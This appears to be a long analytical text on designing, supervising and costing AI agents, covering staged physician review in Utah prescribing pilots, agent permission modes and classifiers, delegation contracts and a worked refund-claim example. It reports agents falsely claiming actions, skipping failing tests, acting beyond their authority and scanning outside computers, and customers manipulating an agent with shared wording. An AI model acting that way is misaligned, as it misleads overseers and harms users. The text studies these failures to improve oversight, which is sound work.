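For this test, L was changed from a measure of response time to a severity score for the type of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime, 6 for fraud and 4 for copyright. With R and A at zero and T at 1, the index passes 0.6 at the second tool call for cybercrime, the fifth for fraud and the eighth for copyright. A deployed gate would first have to identify the type of harm, which is much of the difficulty.

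The team also tested the gate only on recordings of the models' past actions, not on live models. They scored the five weaker models by searching chat replies for phrases such as "I cannot", which can miss refusals. Since every task was harmful, a gate that stopped everything would have scored 100%. The most useful part of the proposal is that designers write the handover threshold down as a requirement and can test it on logs before anyone relies on it, which they could also do with a better index.

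### Loosening supervision in stages

A team can also begin with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates, as in Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm at every stage.

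The supervision goal changes between stages. For the first 100 patients, the physician can prevent a bad prescription. After that, the patient may already have the medicine when the physician sees the decision, so the physician can only aim to find and correct mistakes before they do much harm. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the treatment could hurt someone.

By the 3/n bound, 100 cases without an error would support an error rate of at most about 3%, and 500 would support about 0.6%. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share q of them, the bound becomes approximately

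3 / (n × q)

With q = 0.5, the limits double to 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Rare harms are also hard to detect in the early cases. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such reaction in the first 500 cases.

Other Utah pilots use different stages. In Doctronic's pilot, which also renews prescriptions, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then about 10% of later renewals, chosen at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Counting each class separately is sensible because success with one type of drug may not carry over to another.

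To pass Legion's pilot, the AI must match physicians' decisions in more than 98% of the first 250 cases, which physicians review before the prescription goes out, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Random samples are then reviewed each month. Nine disagreements in the 1,000 cases would be a pass, but would only support the claim that the true disagreement rate is at most about 1.6%, not 1%. A physician who tends to accept the AI's answer, perhaps because of fatigue, would also raise the agreement rate, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean the AI is good. Physicians could write down their own decision before seeing the AI's, though this would take more time.

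Critics object to the later stages. Public Citizen complains in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". When Utah's medical board raised a similar concern about Doctronic, the Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician reviewed every renewal in the first phase. This answers the concern only for the first patients.

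Occasional review can still be reasonable if mistakes are easy to correct and the sample is large enough to reveal a change. Suppose physicians checked 20 acne prescriptions a week and the AI's error rate rose to 5%. Even if they caught every error in the sample, they would have a 36% chance of finding none that week. If Nolla replaced the model, the physicians would have to start full review again.

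## How deployed AI agents are given work, compared with goal refinement

In the Utah pilots, someone wrote down the AI's task, its limits and the points at which a clinician takes over before the AI handled its first patient. Most AI agents start work with much less preparation. A developer at the shop might type "the returns page is slow, please fix it" into a coding agent and leave it to work alone. Nobody has split this goal into smaller ones or decided what counts as fixed, so the agent has to do most of this planning as it works.

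### From a request to an action

Besides the request, a coding agent reads a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever built the product, and often a file in which the team describes the project and how its members like to work.

A permission mode then determines what the agent can do without asking. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes several modes. In manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In plan mode, it can explore the code and write a plan, but normally cannot edit anything until the developer approves the plan. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, reach unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to be prompted by hostile text the agent has read.

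Auto mode became the default in Claude Code on most plans in August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, cites an Anthropic test in which only 13.6% of 1,053 people refused a planted dangerous command, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex: a sandbox, which limits what the agent can access, and an approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask for approval. The operating system enforces the sandbox, so it does not depend on the agent's cooperation. For its own staff, OpenAI also has a network policy that blocks some destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

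A limit that the developer types into the conversation is weaker. If the developer tells Claude Code not to upload its changes to the shared code ("don't push"), the classifier will block uploads. But the classifier finds this instruction by rereading the conversation before each decision. When a long conversation is condensed to save space, the instruction can disappear, so Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

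An agent can also hand part of the job to sub-agents, which have their own instructions and tools. While working on the returns page, it might send a sub-agent to search the code. According to Anthropic, the main agent in Claude Code decides when to use a sub-agent by comparing the task with short descriptions of those available. Codex starts a new agent only when the user explicitly asks for one, according to OpenAI's *Subagents*.

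In both products, sub-agents inherit limits from the session that started them, although a Claude Code user can also set a sub-agent's tools and permissions separately. Inheritance alone can leave a sub-agent with far more access than its task needs. For example, if a user defines a Claude Code sub-agent without listing its tools, it gets most of its parent's tools. By contrast, Claude Code's built-in sub-agent for searching code cannot edit files.

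Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how much refinement happens during the work. It examines why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work. In 35% of cases, the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it stopped to ask about a vague or incomplete request. A KAOS analyst would settle both kinds of question before assigning the goal. In another 12%, the agent lacked credentials or access, which a realizability test could have revealed.

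Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In 5% of interruptions, they changed the requirements. Claude classified the reasons, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. The data come from before auto mode became the default, so the agent may now stop less often.

### Splitting a task until somebody can check the result

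In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a more careful way to hand over work. They imagine a market in which people and AI agents hire one another, and they want each handover to specify who has authority, who is accountable and how to tell when the work is done. The paper reports no experiments.

Before delegating a task, the delegator considers eleven characteristics of it, including its difficulty, its cost, how serious a failure would be and how much private information it involves. Two of them affect most of what follows:

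- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply somebody can check the result. If a computer can check a mathematical proof, it does not matter whether anyone trusts the agent that wrote it. Open-ended research is much harder to check, so it needs a trusted agent or expensive oversight.
- Reversibility is how far somebody can undo the effects. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it is not.

The central rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that a delegator may hand over a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available check, such as an automated test.

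The delegator may draw up several ways of splitting the task and collect estimates of the cost, duration and chance of success of each. People and agents then bid for the pieces. The winning bidder agrees to a contract that sets out how the work will be checked, the progress reports required and the penalties for failure. The contract also protects the bidder, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels the task.

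Tomašev and colleagues list four ways to verify a result. The delegator can inspect it, a trusted third party can audit it, the agent can supply a cryptographic proof, or several agents can judge it and be rewarded for agreeing with the majority. The last two have limits for language models. A cryptographic proof can show that a program ran correctly on a given input, but not that the program decides refund claims correctly. A majority of agents can also be wrong, especially if they are copies of the same model.

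A check makes it possible to try again. Suppose five agents each succeed in 95% of cases, so that the whole chain succeeds in about 77%. If a check catches 80% of each agent's failures, and a second attempt also succeeds in 95% of cases, each step now succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and the chain with probability 0.988⁵ ≈ 0.94. This assumes that the check never rejects good work and that the second attempt is independent of the first. An agent that misreads a letter once may well misread it again, so it may be better to give the second attempt to a different agent.

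Retrying a failed task works only if the first attempt did no lasting harm. Tomašev and colleagues therefore let the delegator reassign reversible tasks automatically, but require it to stop or call a person when a critical, irreversible task fails. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of almost a million agent actions appeared to be irreversible. Automatic reassignment could cover most actions, although the irreversible ones may include many of the most harmful mistakes.

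The delegator can skip this procedure for tasks below a "complexity floor". These tasks are short, predictable and unimportant, so negotiating and checking would cost more than the tasks are worth.

### Passing permission and liability down a chain

An agent that wins a task may hire another agent for part of it. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to shrink at each step, so that each agent passes on only the access the next one needs. They suggest a digital token that might let an agent read one project folder and nothing else. Each agent could add restrictions to the token before passing it on.

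Shrinking permissions is stricter than the inheritance in Claude Code and Codex. It also complements the permission check in Secure Tropos, which finds agents with too little permission for their task, by preventing agents from having too much.

Common protocols for connecting agents did not support this well when the paper appeared in February 2026. MCP, a standard way for models to use outside tools, gives an agent all the functions of any tool it may use, with no built-in option for read-only access. A2A, a standard for communication between agents, treats a task as complete when the agent marks it complete. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding fields that specify what evidence the agent must supply.

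Each agent in a chain is accountable to the one that hired it, even when a subcontractor is at fault. The customer cannot be expected to audit every agent in a long chain, so the proposal adds "liability firebreaks". At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human customer for new authority. A person or company would still have to take responsibility for an AI agent's promise. The proposal includes deposits and insurance, but it remains unclear who would provide them and at what price.

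### Where the two stopping rules disagree

KAOS stops splitting a goal when one agent can be responsible for it, which requires the goal to be realizable by that agent. Contract-first decomposition stops splitting a task when somebody can check the result, so each method leaves some tasks whole that the other would split.

| Task for the refund model | Can the model realize it? | Is the result easy to check? |
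|---|---|---|
| Summarise each customer's letter without leaving out a complaint | Yes, because it can read the letter and write the summary | No, because the checker has to read the letter too |
| Get an approved refund into the customer's bank account within three days | No, because it does not control the bank | Yes, because the bank's records show the payment |

Splitting the summary task only partly solves its problem. The shop could ask the model to list every complaint with the sentence that contains it. A program could then confirm that each sentence is in the letter, which would catch complaints the model invented but not ones it left out. Finding those would still require somebody to read the letter. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some tasks are hard to verify, and they give these to trusted agents or oversee them more closely, so their rule is less strict in practice than it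 first appears.

For the refund, a KAOS analyst would make the payment program responsible for sending the order and treat the bank's part as an expectation. Contract-first decomposition alone could leave the task undivided. Bidding should then expose the problem, because the delegator has to find an agent with the right capabilities. But bidding depends on agents judging their own abilities well, and Tomašev and colleagues note that current models are prone to overconfidence.

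A more basic difference is that KAOS requires an argument that meeting the subgoals is enough to meet the larger goal. Suppose the coding agent splits the work on the returns page into three checkable tasks: speed up a database query, shrink the images and pass the existing tests. It could pass every check and still leave the page slow because of an advertisement that takes ten seconds to load. The developer can easily discover this by opening the page. But when a delegator has split a task because nobody could check the whole, there may be no such test. The checks on the parts then support the larger goal only if somebody has argued, as KAOS requires, that passing all of them is enough.

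### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied problems with agents from the user's point of view. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and looked for cases in which an agent did a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

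The researchers developed 23 categories of failure by reading posts, and a language model suggested categories they had missed. A model then classified the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted these failures into seven groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
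| Not following instructions or plans | 26.8% | It departs from a plan the user approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | It reports an action it never took |
| Misjudging its authority | 15.7% | It changes things outside the task |
| Poor social conduct | 6.8% | It sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | It reveals customers' names |
| Passing a check but missing the point | 1.9% | It skips failing tests instead of fixing the code |

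These are shares of complaints, not failure rates, because the collection does not show how many tasks went well. It also leans towards coding communities. When the researchers compared the classifier with their own reading of 95 posts, 95% of the failures it reported were correct, but it missed about a third of the failures they had found.

The researchers then asked 73 experienced users about failures they had encountered. Only half could describe a specific one without help. Each participant then read scenarios for five of the categories. Of the 16 who read about an agent that was too flattering or apologetic, 13 had experienced this, although nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Only one of the 14 who read about an agent exposing information had seen it happen. How common a category was on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (correlation 0.03).

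Participants also tended to rate the more serious failures, such as bypassing a security control or taking a consequential action without asking, as harder to notice. The ratings are opinions, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category, but they give the shop a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that an agent is behaving well.

Better refinement could have helped with some of these failures. In the largest category, at 15.4%, the agent kept running without making progress. A request with no deadline has the problem of unbounded achievement. A time limit would let a program stop the agent, though it would not make the agent succeed. An agent's report of its work is an image of that work, so it needs an accuracy goal. Since 10.3% of the failures were false reports of what the agent had done, someone or something other than the agent should check that this goal is met.

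Refinement would have helped less with the 13.0% of failures in which the agent ignored an explicit instruction. Even so, changing the instructions was the most common long-term remedy described by participants who had experienced a failure, at 36%. For failures of authority, they were more likely to change the agent's permissions, which fits the problem better.

### How teams write requirements for agents

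Users on Reddit mostly describe agents that somebody else built. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 people in Europe, Canada and the United States who build them. From the interviews, they developed a theory called BARD (Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery), in which teams repeat four activities:

1. They start from a vague need and decide which parts call for an AI agent and which for ordinary software.
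2. They build a version, choosing the model and tools and writing the system prompt.
3. They run it repeatedly on test cases and unusual cases, and the client decides whether its behaviour is good enough.
4. They turn failures into new requirements for the next round.

One team had an agent that analysed computer logs, with a system prompt to act as an analyst. The agent began writing scripts to scan outside computers, which nobody had thought to forbid. The developer proposed rewriting the prompt. In KAOS terms, the failure revealed a missing Avoid goal. Rewriting the prompt would only have given the agent another instruction, whereas blocking its network access would have enforced the goal.

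The system prompt often serves as the main requirements document, and practitioners disagreed about whether writing it is requirements work or implementation. Zave and Jackson's argument, D, S ⊢ R, compares what the machine does (S) with what the customer wants (R). If the prompt is the only statement of both, this comparison is impossible, and an agent that follows the prompt perfectly looks correct even when the prompt is bad.

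In BARD, the test cases partly fill this gap because they record which behaviour the client will accept. One practitioner described aiming for a threshold the client finds acceptable, and another said that defining requirements should be "synonymous with defining the evaluation criteria". Requirements defined this way are easy to check, but they cover only the situations in the tests.

Cannavale and colleagues contrast their theory with KAOS and Tropos, which they say assume a rational agent whose reasoning an engineer has written. This is close to Yu and Zhao's objection, and the KAOS definition of an agent does not require this assumption either. A clearer difference is that obstacle analysis looks for failures before anyone builds the agent, while the teams in the interviews learned about failures by watching their agents work, which can reveal problems that nobody would have predicted.

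The study relies on what practitioners said about their work, and the researchers did not examine prompts or test cases. Most participants worked in small or medium-sized teams. The researchers expect the theory to fit less well where safety rules require detailed specifications in advance. Even in this sample, the team on one small project wrote a simple specification at the start and hardly had to change it.

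### The two practices side by side

The table compares KAOS as its authors describe it with common practice for deployed agents. Many projects fall somewhere in between.

| Question | Goal refinement in KAOS | Deployed AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who refines the goal? | An analyst, with the people who want the system | Partly the team that writes the prompt, but largely the agent |
| When? | Mostly before the agent starts work | During the work, and often differently each time |
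| Who holds permission? | The model lists what each agent can observe and set, but not who allowed it | The user or company sets modes and rules, and sub-agents inherit many of them |
| What counts as done? | The goal's definition holds | The agent reports that it has finished and the user accepts, or it passes enough tests |
| What happens on failure? | The design includes responses to the obstacles that the analyst foresaw | The agent tries again, the user steps in, or the team changes the prompt |
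| What record remains? | A goal model that links each task to its reason and its agent | A log of actions, the finished work and the latest prompt |

A log can show that the coding agent deleted a file at 14:03, but not which goal the deletion was supposed to serve. Readers can use a goal model to find out why somebody wanted old files removed, but it doesn't record whether anyone removed them. Mittal and colleagues recommend grouping an agent's actions by goal and subgoal when showing them to users, instead of listing them in chronological order. This would combine some of the advantages of logs and goal models.

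### When the agent refines its own goal

In KAOS, the analyst stops refining at a leaf goal, which is assigned to a named agent. An AI agent that receives a leaf goal may keep refining it. Asked to speed up the returns page, the coding agent might improve a slow database query, or it might store ready-made copies of the page, which load quickly but show customers out-of-date claims. Both meet the speed goal, but storing copies violates the goal that customers see accurate records. Nobody compared the two options in advance because the agent came up with them only after it received the goal.

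This makes it hard to give the agent the right access. The agent needs access to the database code to improve the query, and to the web server to store copies. If the shop has to set permissions before it knows the plan, it will probably allow both. An agent that refines its own goals therefore tends to receive more access than any single plan requires.

Letting an agent plan with read-only access and then granting it only the permissions its plan needs would solve much of this problem. Claude Code's plan mode provides the read-only planning, but when the developer approves the plan, the session switches to a general permission mode rather than to permissions made for that plan. The agent can also depart from the plan after approval, and departures from the expected course of the work made up 11.5% of the failures that Mittal and colleagues found.

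Sub-agents raise the question of whose behaviour the responsibility rule covers. The simplest answer is to treat the main agent and its sub-agents as a single agent. What this combined agent controls is then everything that any member controls:

Ctrl(team) = Ctrl(ag₁) ∪ Ctrl(ag₂) ∪ … ∪ Ctrl(agₙ)

If the main agent can't edit the returns record but a sub-agent can, the team as a whole can edit it, and the analyst has to plan for that. Two sub-agents may also try to change the same file, which conflicts with the KAOS rule that each variable has only one controller. Claude Code can give a sub-agent its own copy of the code, but somebody still has to combine the copies afterwards.

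The main agent has the same problem as a human supervisor, because it sees only a sub-agent's summary. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier reviews the sub-agent's work before the main agent reads the summary. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a warning but still delivers the summary, so the main agent has to decide how to respond.

If the agent splits the work differently each time, a success rate for "improve the query" is also little help in judging runs where the agent never touches the query. The shop can still measure how often the page ends up fast and accurate, because that goal stays the same whichever subgoals the agent chooses.

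The last goal a person wrote is effectively the leaf, so it has to include whatever the analyst would otherwise have put into the smaller goals. Instead of "the returns page is slow, please fix it", the developer could write that the page must load within two seconds, that it must always show the current records, and that the agent should stop and report after three hours. The permission settings could let the agent change the code and a test database but not the live one. The agent would still choose its own method, but storing out-of-date copies would now clearly break the goal.

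### What each practice could borrow

Developers who use AI agents could ask, as in KAOS, what a goal is for, what the agent would need to observe and control, and whether the subgoals in its plan are enough to meet the goal. An agent could draft the answers for a person to correct. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, so building a goal model would often take longer than the work itself. The effort is easier to justify when the agent will do the same job thousands of times, as the refund model does, or when it could do something irreversible.

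KAOS analysts could borrow the rule that somebody must be able to check the result, and stop splitting a goal only when one agent can realize it and somebody can check with reasonable effort whether the agent did. This would have drawn attention to the summary of customers' letters before the shop relied on it. However, the rule would create more subgoals, more handovers and more checking work. It also risks replacing the goal with whatever is easy to test, as when an agent that has to make the tests pass skips them.

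Analysts could also run a prototype early to look for obstacles, as the teams in the BARD study do. The prototype needs to run where its failures do no harm, but Anthropic's incidents in 2026 showed that developers can be wrong about whether a test environment is closed.

Revising requirements after each failure also risks reducing them to whatever the agent happens to achieve. Suppose the shop wanted 99% of claims decided correctly, the agent reaches 94%, and everyone agrees to accept 94%. That may be a sensible compromise, but keeping the original target in the goal model, alongside the new target and the name of the person who accepted it, would let the shop see how much it had given up.

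## Choosing between assignments: a worked example with numbers

Testing what agents can do and how well they do it rules out some assignments but usually leaves several that would work, and the analyst then has to rank them. Engineers argued about how to do this long before there were learned agents. They call the problem function allocation, which means deciding which jobs in a system go to people and which to machines.

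### Comparing people with machines

The best-known method is a list from a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reproduce its 11 statements in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Six cover what people did better than the machines of the time, such as perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement. The other five cover what machines did better, such as routine tasks, calculation and doing many things at once. Read literally, the list means that each job should go to whichever side does it better.

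The report itself warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and Fitts eventually called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". A language model that reads a customer's complaint and works out what went wrong already does several things in the list's human column.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level of automation. A shop could therefore fully automate recording returned goods and paying refunds, while leaving people more control over which refunds to approve.

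The main criticism of this tradition comes from Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (the initials stand for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They argue that asking "who does what" cannot work, because automation changes people's work instead of just taking over part of it. If a shop replaces its clerks with a model, the remaining staff become reviewers, and how well they decided claims does not show how well they will spot the model's mistakes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, similarly warned that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operators instead of removing them.

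De Winter and Dodou reply that the critics' alternative, designing people and machines to work well together, gives no explicit answer on whether a particular job should be automated. They also point out that the 1951 report already warned that people may fail to take over when a machine breaks down and that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose some of their skill.

Somebody has to assign the job, but they should compare whole arrangements, including any new work each one creates for people. A 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, cited in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024), concluded that function allocation is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between alternative allocations.

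### Scoring and simulating whole designs

KAOS has a quick way to compare alternatives and a more thorough one. The quick way, which van Lamsweerde describes in *Reasoning About Alternative Requirements Options*, is a weighted score. The analyst gives each criterion a weight and each option a score between 0 and 1, calculated from something measurable:

score = 1 − |ideal value − expected value| / maximum acceptable value

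In van Lamsweerde's example, a program that schedules meetings has to find out when people are free. Ideally it would never contact them, and four contacts per person is the most anyone will accept. Asking by email takes two contacts, so it scores 0.5 on this criterion. Email scores 0.73 overall, compared with 0.55 for reading people's electronic diaries, largely because accurate information has half of the total weight. If accuracy had a weight of 0.2 and speed 0.6, the diaries would score 0.73 and email 0.61. The choice therefore depends on the weights, which the stakeholders still have to agree on.

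*Simulating and optimising design decisions in quantitative goal models* (Heaven and Letier, 2011) automates the more thorough way, building on the equations that calculate parent goals' probabilities from those of their leaf goals. A program draws a value for each uncertain quantity, such as a driving time, checks whether the top goals are met, and repeats this many times. The share of runs that meet a goal estimates how often the design would meet it.

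A second program searches for good designs. Even ten leaf goals with three candidates each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 assignments, too many to examine by hand. The program looks for designs that no other design dominates. One design dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the others. Heaven and Letier used this search on the London ambulance system to find low-cost designs that did well on the 8-minute and 14-minute targets. The search produces a shortlist, and someone still has to choose from it by weighing faster response times against cost.

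The method takes more work than a weighted score because the analyst needs probability distributions and has to program the model. In *Analysis of Design Decisions for Plastic Card Fraud Detection Systems*, Busari and Letier apply RADAR, a later and simpler modelling language, to a problem much like refunds. However, a pocket calculator is enough when there are only a few options.

### The refund goals and their candidates

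Suppose the shop gets 2,000 refund claims a day and now allows itself 48 hours to pay them. All the figures in this example are invented. The two goals are

Requested(c) ∧ Valid(c) ⇒ ◊≤48h Paid(c)

¬Valid(c) ⇒ ¬Paid(c)

where c is a claim. The analyst refines them into four leaf goals, and considers a clerk, a language-model agent and a fixed program for each.

| Leaf goal | Time allowed | Clerk | Language-model agent | Fixed program |
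|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the order and the return accurately | 12 hours | Yes, but slowly | No, it sees only what others have recorded | Yes, using warehouse scans |
| Decide whether the claim is valid | 24 hours | Yes | Yes | Only if dates settle it |
| Pay the approved claims and no others | 12 hours | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but it would control the money | Yes |
| Handle exceptions, such as missing records | Part of the 24 hours for deciding | Yes | Only by asking the customer | No |

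If the facts are accurate, every decision is right and on time, and the payments match the decisions, both parent goals hold. The fixed program is the obvious choice for recording and paying, and the clerks are the obvious choice for exceptions. Deciding validity is harder to assign because the shop refunds faulty goods even after the normal deadline, and customers describe the faults in their own words. A program that compares dates can't decide those claims.

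### Three ways to decide 2,000 claims

A clerk takes 4 minutes to decide a claim and gets 2% wrong. The agent gets 4% wrong. A reviewer takes 1 minute to check one of the agent's decisions and catches 70% of its errors. A working day is 7 hours, or 420 minutes.

| Assignment | Errors a day | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide | 2,000 × 0.02 = 40 | 2,000 × 4 / 420 ≈ 19.05, so 20 clerks |
| Agent decides alone | 2,000 × 0.04 = 80 | None |
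| Agent decides, reviewers check every claim | 80 × 0.3 = 24 | 2,000 × 1 / 420 ≈ 4.8, so 5 reviewers |

The agent and the reviewers together make fewer errors than the clerks and need only a quarter of the staff, so assigning them the job is better on both measures. Under a literal reading of the Fitts list, the clerks would get the job because they make half as many errors as the agent alone.

The figure of five reviewers is slightly too low, because somebody has to redo the claims that the agent got wrong. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this in its formula for the cost of delegating a task:

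C_a + C_v + (1 − p) × φ × C_w

Here C_a is the cost of running the AI, C_v the cost of checking its answer, p the probability that the answer is right, φ the share of errors that the check catches, and C_w the cost of a person doing the task. Leaving out C_a, the staff time for each refund claim is

1 + 0.04 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.112 minutes

or 2,224 minutes a day. Five reviewers have only 2,100 minutes, so the queue grows by 124 minutes of work every day. After 17 working days, a new claim waits a full day before anyone looks at it, and the shop starts to miss its deadline even though nobody has made more mistakes. It needs a sixth person.

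Even with a good catch rate, reviewers can add errors by overturning correct decisions. The agent gets 1,920 claims right each day. If reviewers wrongly reversed 1% of these, they would add about 19 errors, for a total of 43, which is more than the clerks make. The shop can avoid most of these added errors by having a clerk decide each disputed claim afresh instead of letting the reviewer reverse it.

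The totals also combine failures of two different goals. Suppose 1,800 of the claims are valid, and the agent's 80 errors are 60 valid claims it refused and 20 invalid claims it paid. It fails on 3.3% of valid claims but on 10% of invalid ones. For a shop that cared mainly about fraud, the agent would be worse than its 4% error rate suggests.

Finally, the warehouse scans might be wrong for 1% of claims. That would add as many as 20 errors a day to every arrangement, because the clerks, the agent and the reviewers all rely on the same record. The ranking would stay the same, but with full review nearly half of the errors would come from the scans, so better scanning might help more than a better model.

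### Splitting the claims by size

Some errors cost more than others. Suppose 1,600 of the claims are for £50 or less and average £20, while the other 400 average £150. The shop could let the agent decide the small claims alone and have reviewers check only the large ones. In this comparison, each error costs the amount of the refund, whether the shop or the customer loses it, and staff time costs £20 an hour.

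| Assignment | Errors a day | Value of wrong decisions | Staff time | Total cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks decide | 40 | £1,840 | 133 hours | £4,510 |
| Agent decides alone | 80 | £3,680 | None | £3,680 |
| Agent decides, reviewers check every claim | 24 | £1,100 | 37 hours | £1,850 |
| Agent decides, reviewers check claims over £50 | 69 | £2,000 | 7 hours | £2,150 |

The split leaves nearly three times as many errors as full review but costs only about £300 more, because most of the extra errors are small. The table leaves out the price of running the model, which is the same in all three arrangements that use it. It also assumes that wrongly refusing a £20 claim costs only £20. If the shop often loses the customer as well, full review has a larger advantage.

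The £50 limit was a guess, and the same figures give a better one. Checking a claim takes 1.112 minutes on average, which costs about 37p. It prevents an error 0.04 × 0.7 = 2.8% of the time. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the refund is more than

£0.37 / 0.028 ≈ £13

A thorough check would catch more errors, but *Delegation and Verification Under AI* points out that a check finds the obvious errors first and that going deeper takes increasingly more effort. If reviewers needed 3 minutes to catch 90% of errors, they would prevent 16 more errors a day at a cost of about £1,350. That is £84 per error, compared with an average refund of £46.

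The shop can also choose which claims to check by features other than size. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers where to spend limited human effort when an AI is more reliable on some questions than on others, given each question's importance and the cost of checking it. Suppose half of the agent's 64 errors on small claims are among the 160 small claims that mention a fault. Checking those 160 would catch about 22 errors, as many as checking the other 1,440. The shop can find such groups only if it records errors by type of claim.

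### If the reviewers catch less

The 70% catch rate is the least certain figure in the comparison. Reviewers who check one claim a minute will come across an error about once every 25 minutes, and tired people miss more. In one minute, they can read the customer's message but can't call the warehouse. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) write in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* that a person's approval is substantive only if that person can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

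If the catch rate falls to 30%, full review leaves 80 × 0.7 = 56 errors a day instead of 24, which is more than the clerks would make. Full review is still cheaper than using the clerks. Both arrangements result in the same number of errors when reviewers catch half.

The lower catch rate also makes checking only the large claims the cheapest arrangement, at about £3,100 a day compared with about £3,270 for full review. Checking small claims stops being worthwhile once reviewers catch fewer than about 45% of errors.

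The shop might not notice if the catch rate fell from 70% to 30%. Reviewers would find 24 errors a day instead of 56, and a manager could easily conclude that the agent had improved. Planting claims with known errors in the queue would show that reviewers were missing more of them. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%. Full review is the cheapest option throughout that range, so the choice does not depend on the rate being exactly 70%.

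The calculation also leaves out how reviewers experience checking about 400 claims a day. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) fits models of task allocation that include the worker's experience as well as the difference in accuracy. A shop that ignored its reviewers' experience could still suffer if they got bored and left or stopped reading the claims.

### If customers learn how to fool the agent

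The figures so far assume that errors are independent, in which case the agent would make between 63 and 97 errors on about 95% of days. But suppose customers discover that it approves any claim saying that the goods leaked and the courier took them away for safety. They share the wording online, and 300 false claims arrive every day, each for £49 to stay under the review limit. The agent approves all of them, which nobody could have predicted from its 4% error rate on old claims.

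If reviewers check only the large claims, the shop loses 300 × £49 = £14,700 a day. If they check everything and still catch 70%, it loses £4,410. But a convincing message may convince a reviewer as well, and if reviewers catch only 30%, the shop loses £10,290. The agent and the reviewer may also rely on the same faulty tool, a problem that *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses.

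A cap enforced by the payment program still limits refunds when the agent and the reviewer are both wrong. Small refunds normally total about £29,000 a day, so the shop might cap them at £32,000. With the false claims, the agent approves £43,700. If true and false claims arrive evenly through the day, the program pays about £10,800 to the fraudsters before it stops, and honest customers have to wait for about £7,800.

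That is a modest saving, although the cap also alerts the staff. The cap would matter much more in a larger attack. If there were 3,000 false claims a day, the shop could lose £147,000 without the cap, but at most £32,000 with it.

A narrower cap that covers only claims without a warehouse scan works better. Every false claim in this attack lacks a scan, because no goods came back. Suppose the shop normally pays about 40 claims without scans a day, worth £800 in total. The program could pay at most £1,000 a day on such claims and send the rest to a clerk. The fraudsters could then get no more than £1,000 a day from the automatic payments, however persuasive their messages were. About 320 claims would wait for a decision, enough work for three clerks for a day. The shop loses less money but has more work, and it must be able to find those three clerks within a day or it will miss the deadline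 for honest customers whose claims are waiting.

Payment caps protect only the goal of not paying invalid claims. If an update made the agent refuse every claim about faulty goods, the program would pay out less than usual and would not reach any cap. The goal of paying valid claims needs its own limit. For example, the program could send refusals to a clerk once they exceed 15% of the day's claims.

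### The record the analyst should leave

On these figures, the shop should let the agent decide, have reviewers check every claim, and have the payment program enforce the caps. The analyst should write down the reasons as well as the choice, because the choice depends on figures that will change. An entry for the goal of deciding validity could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service, who approved the assignment and answers for wrong decisions |
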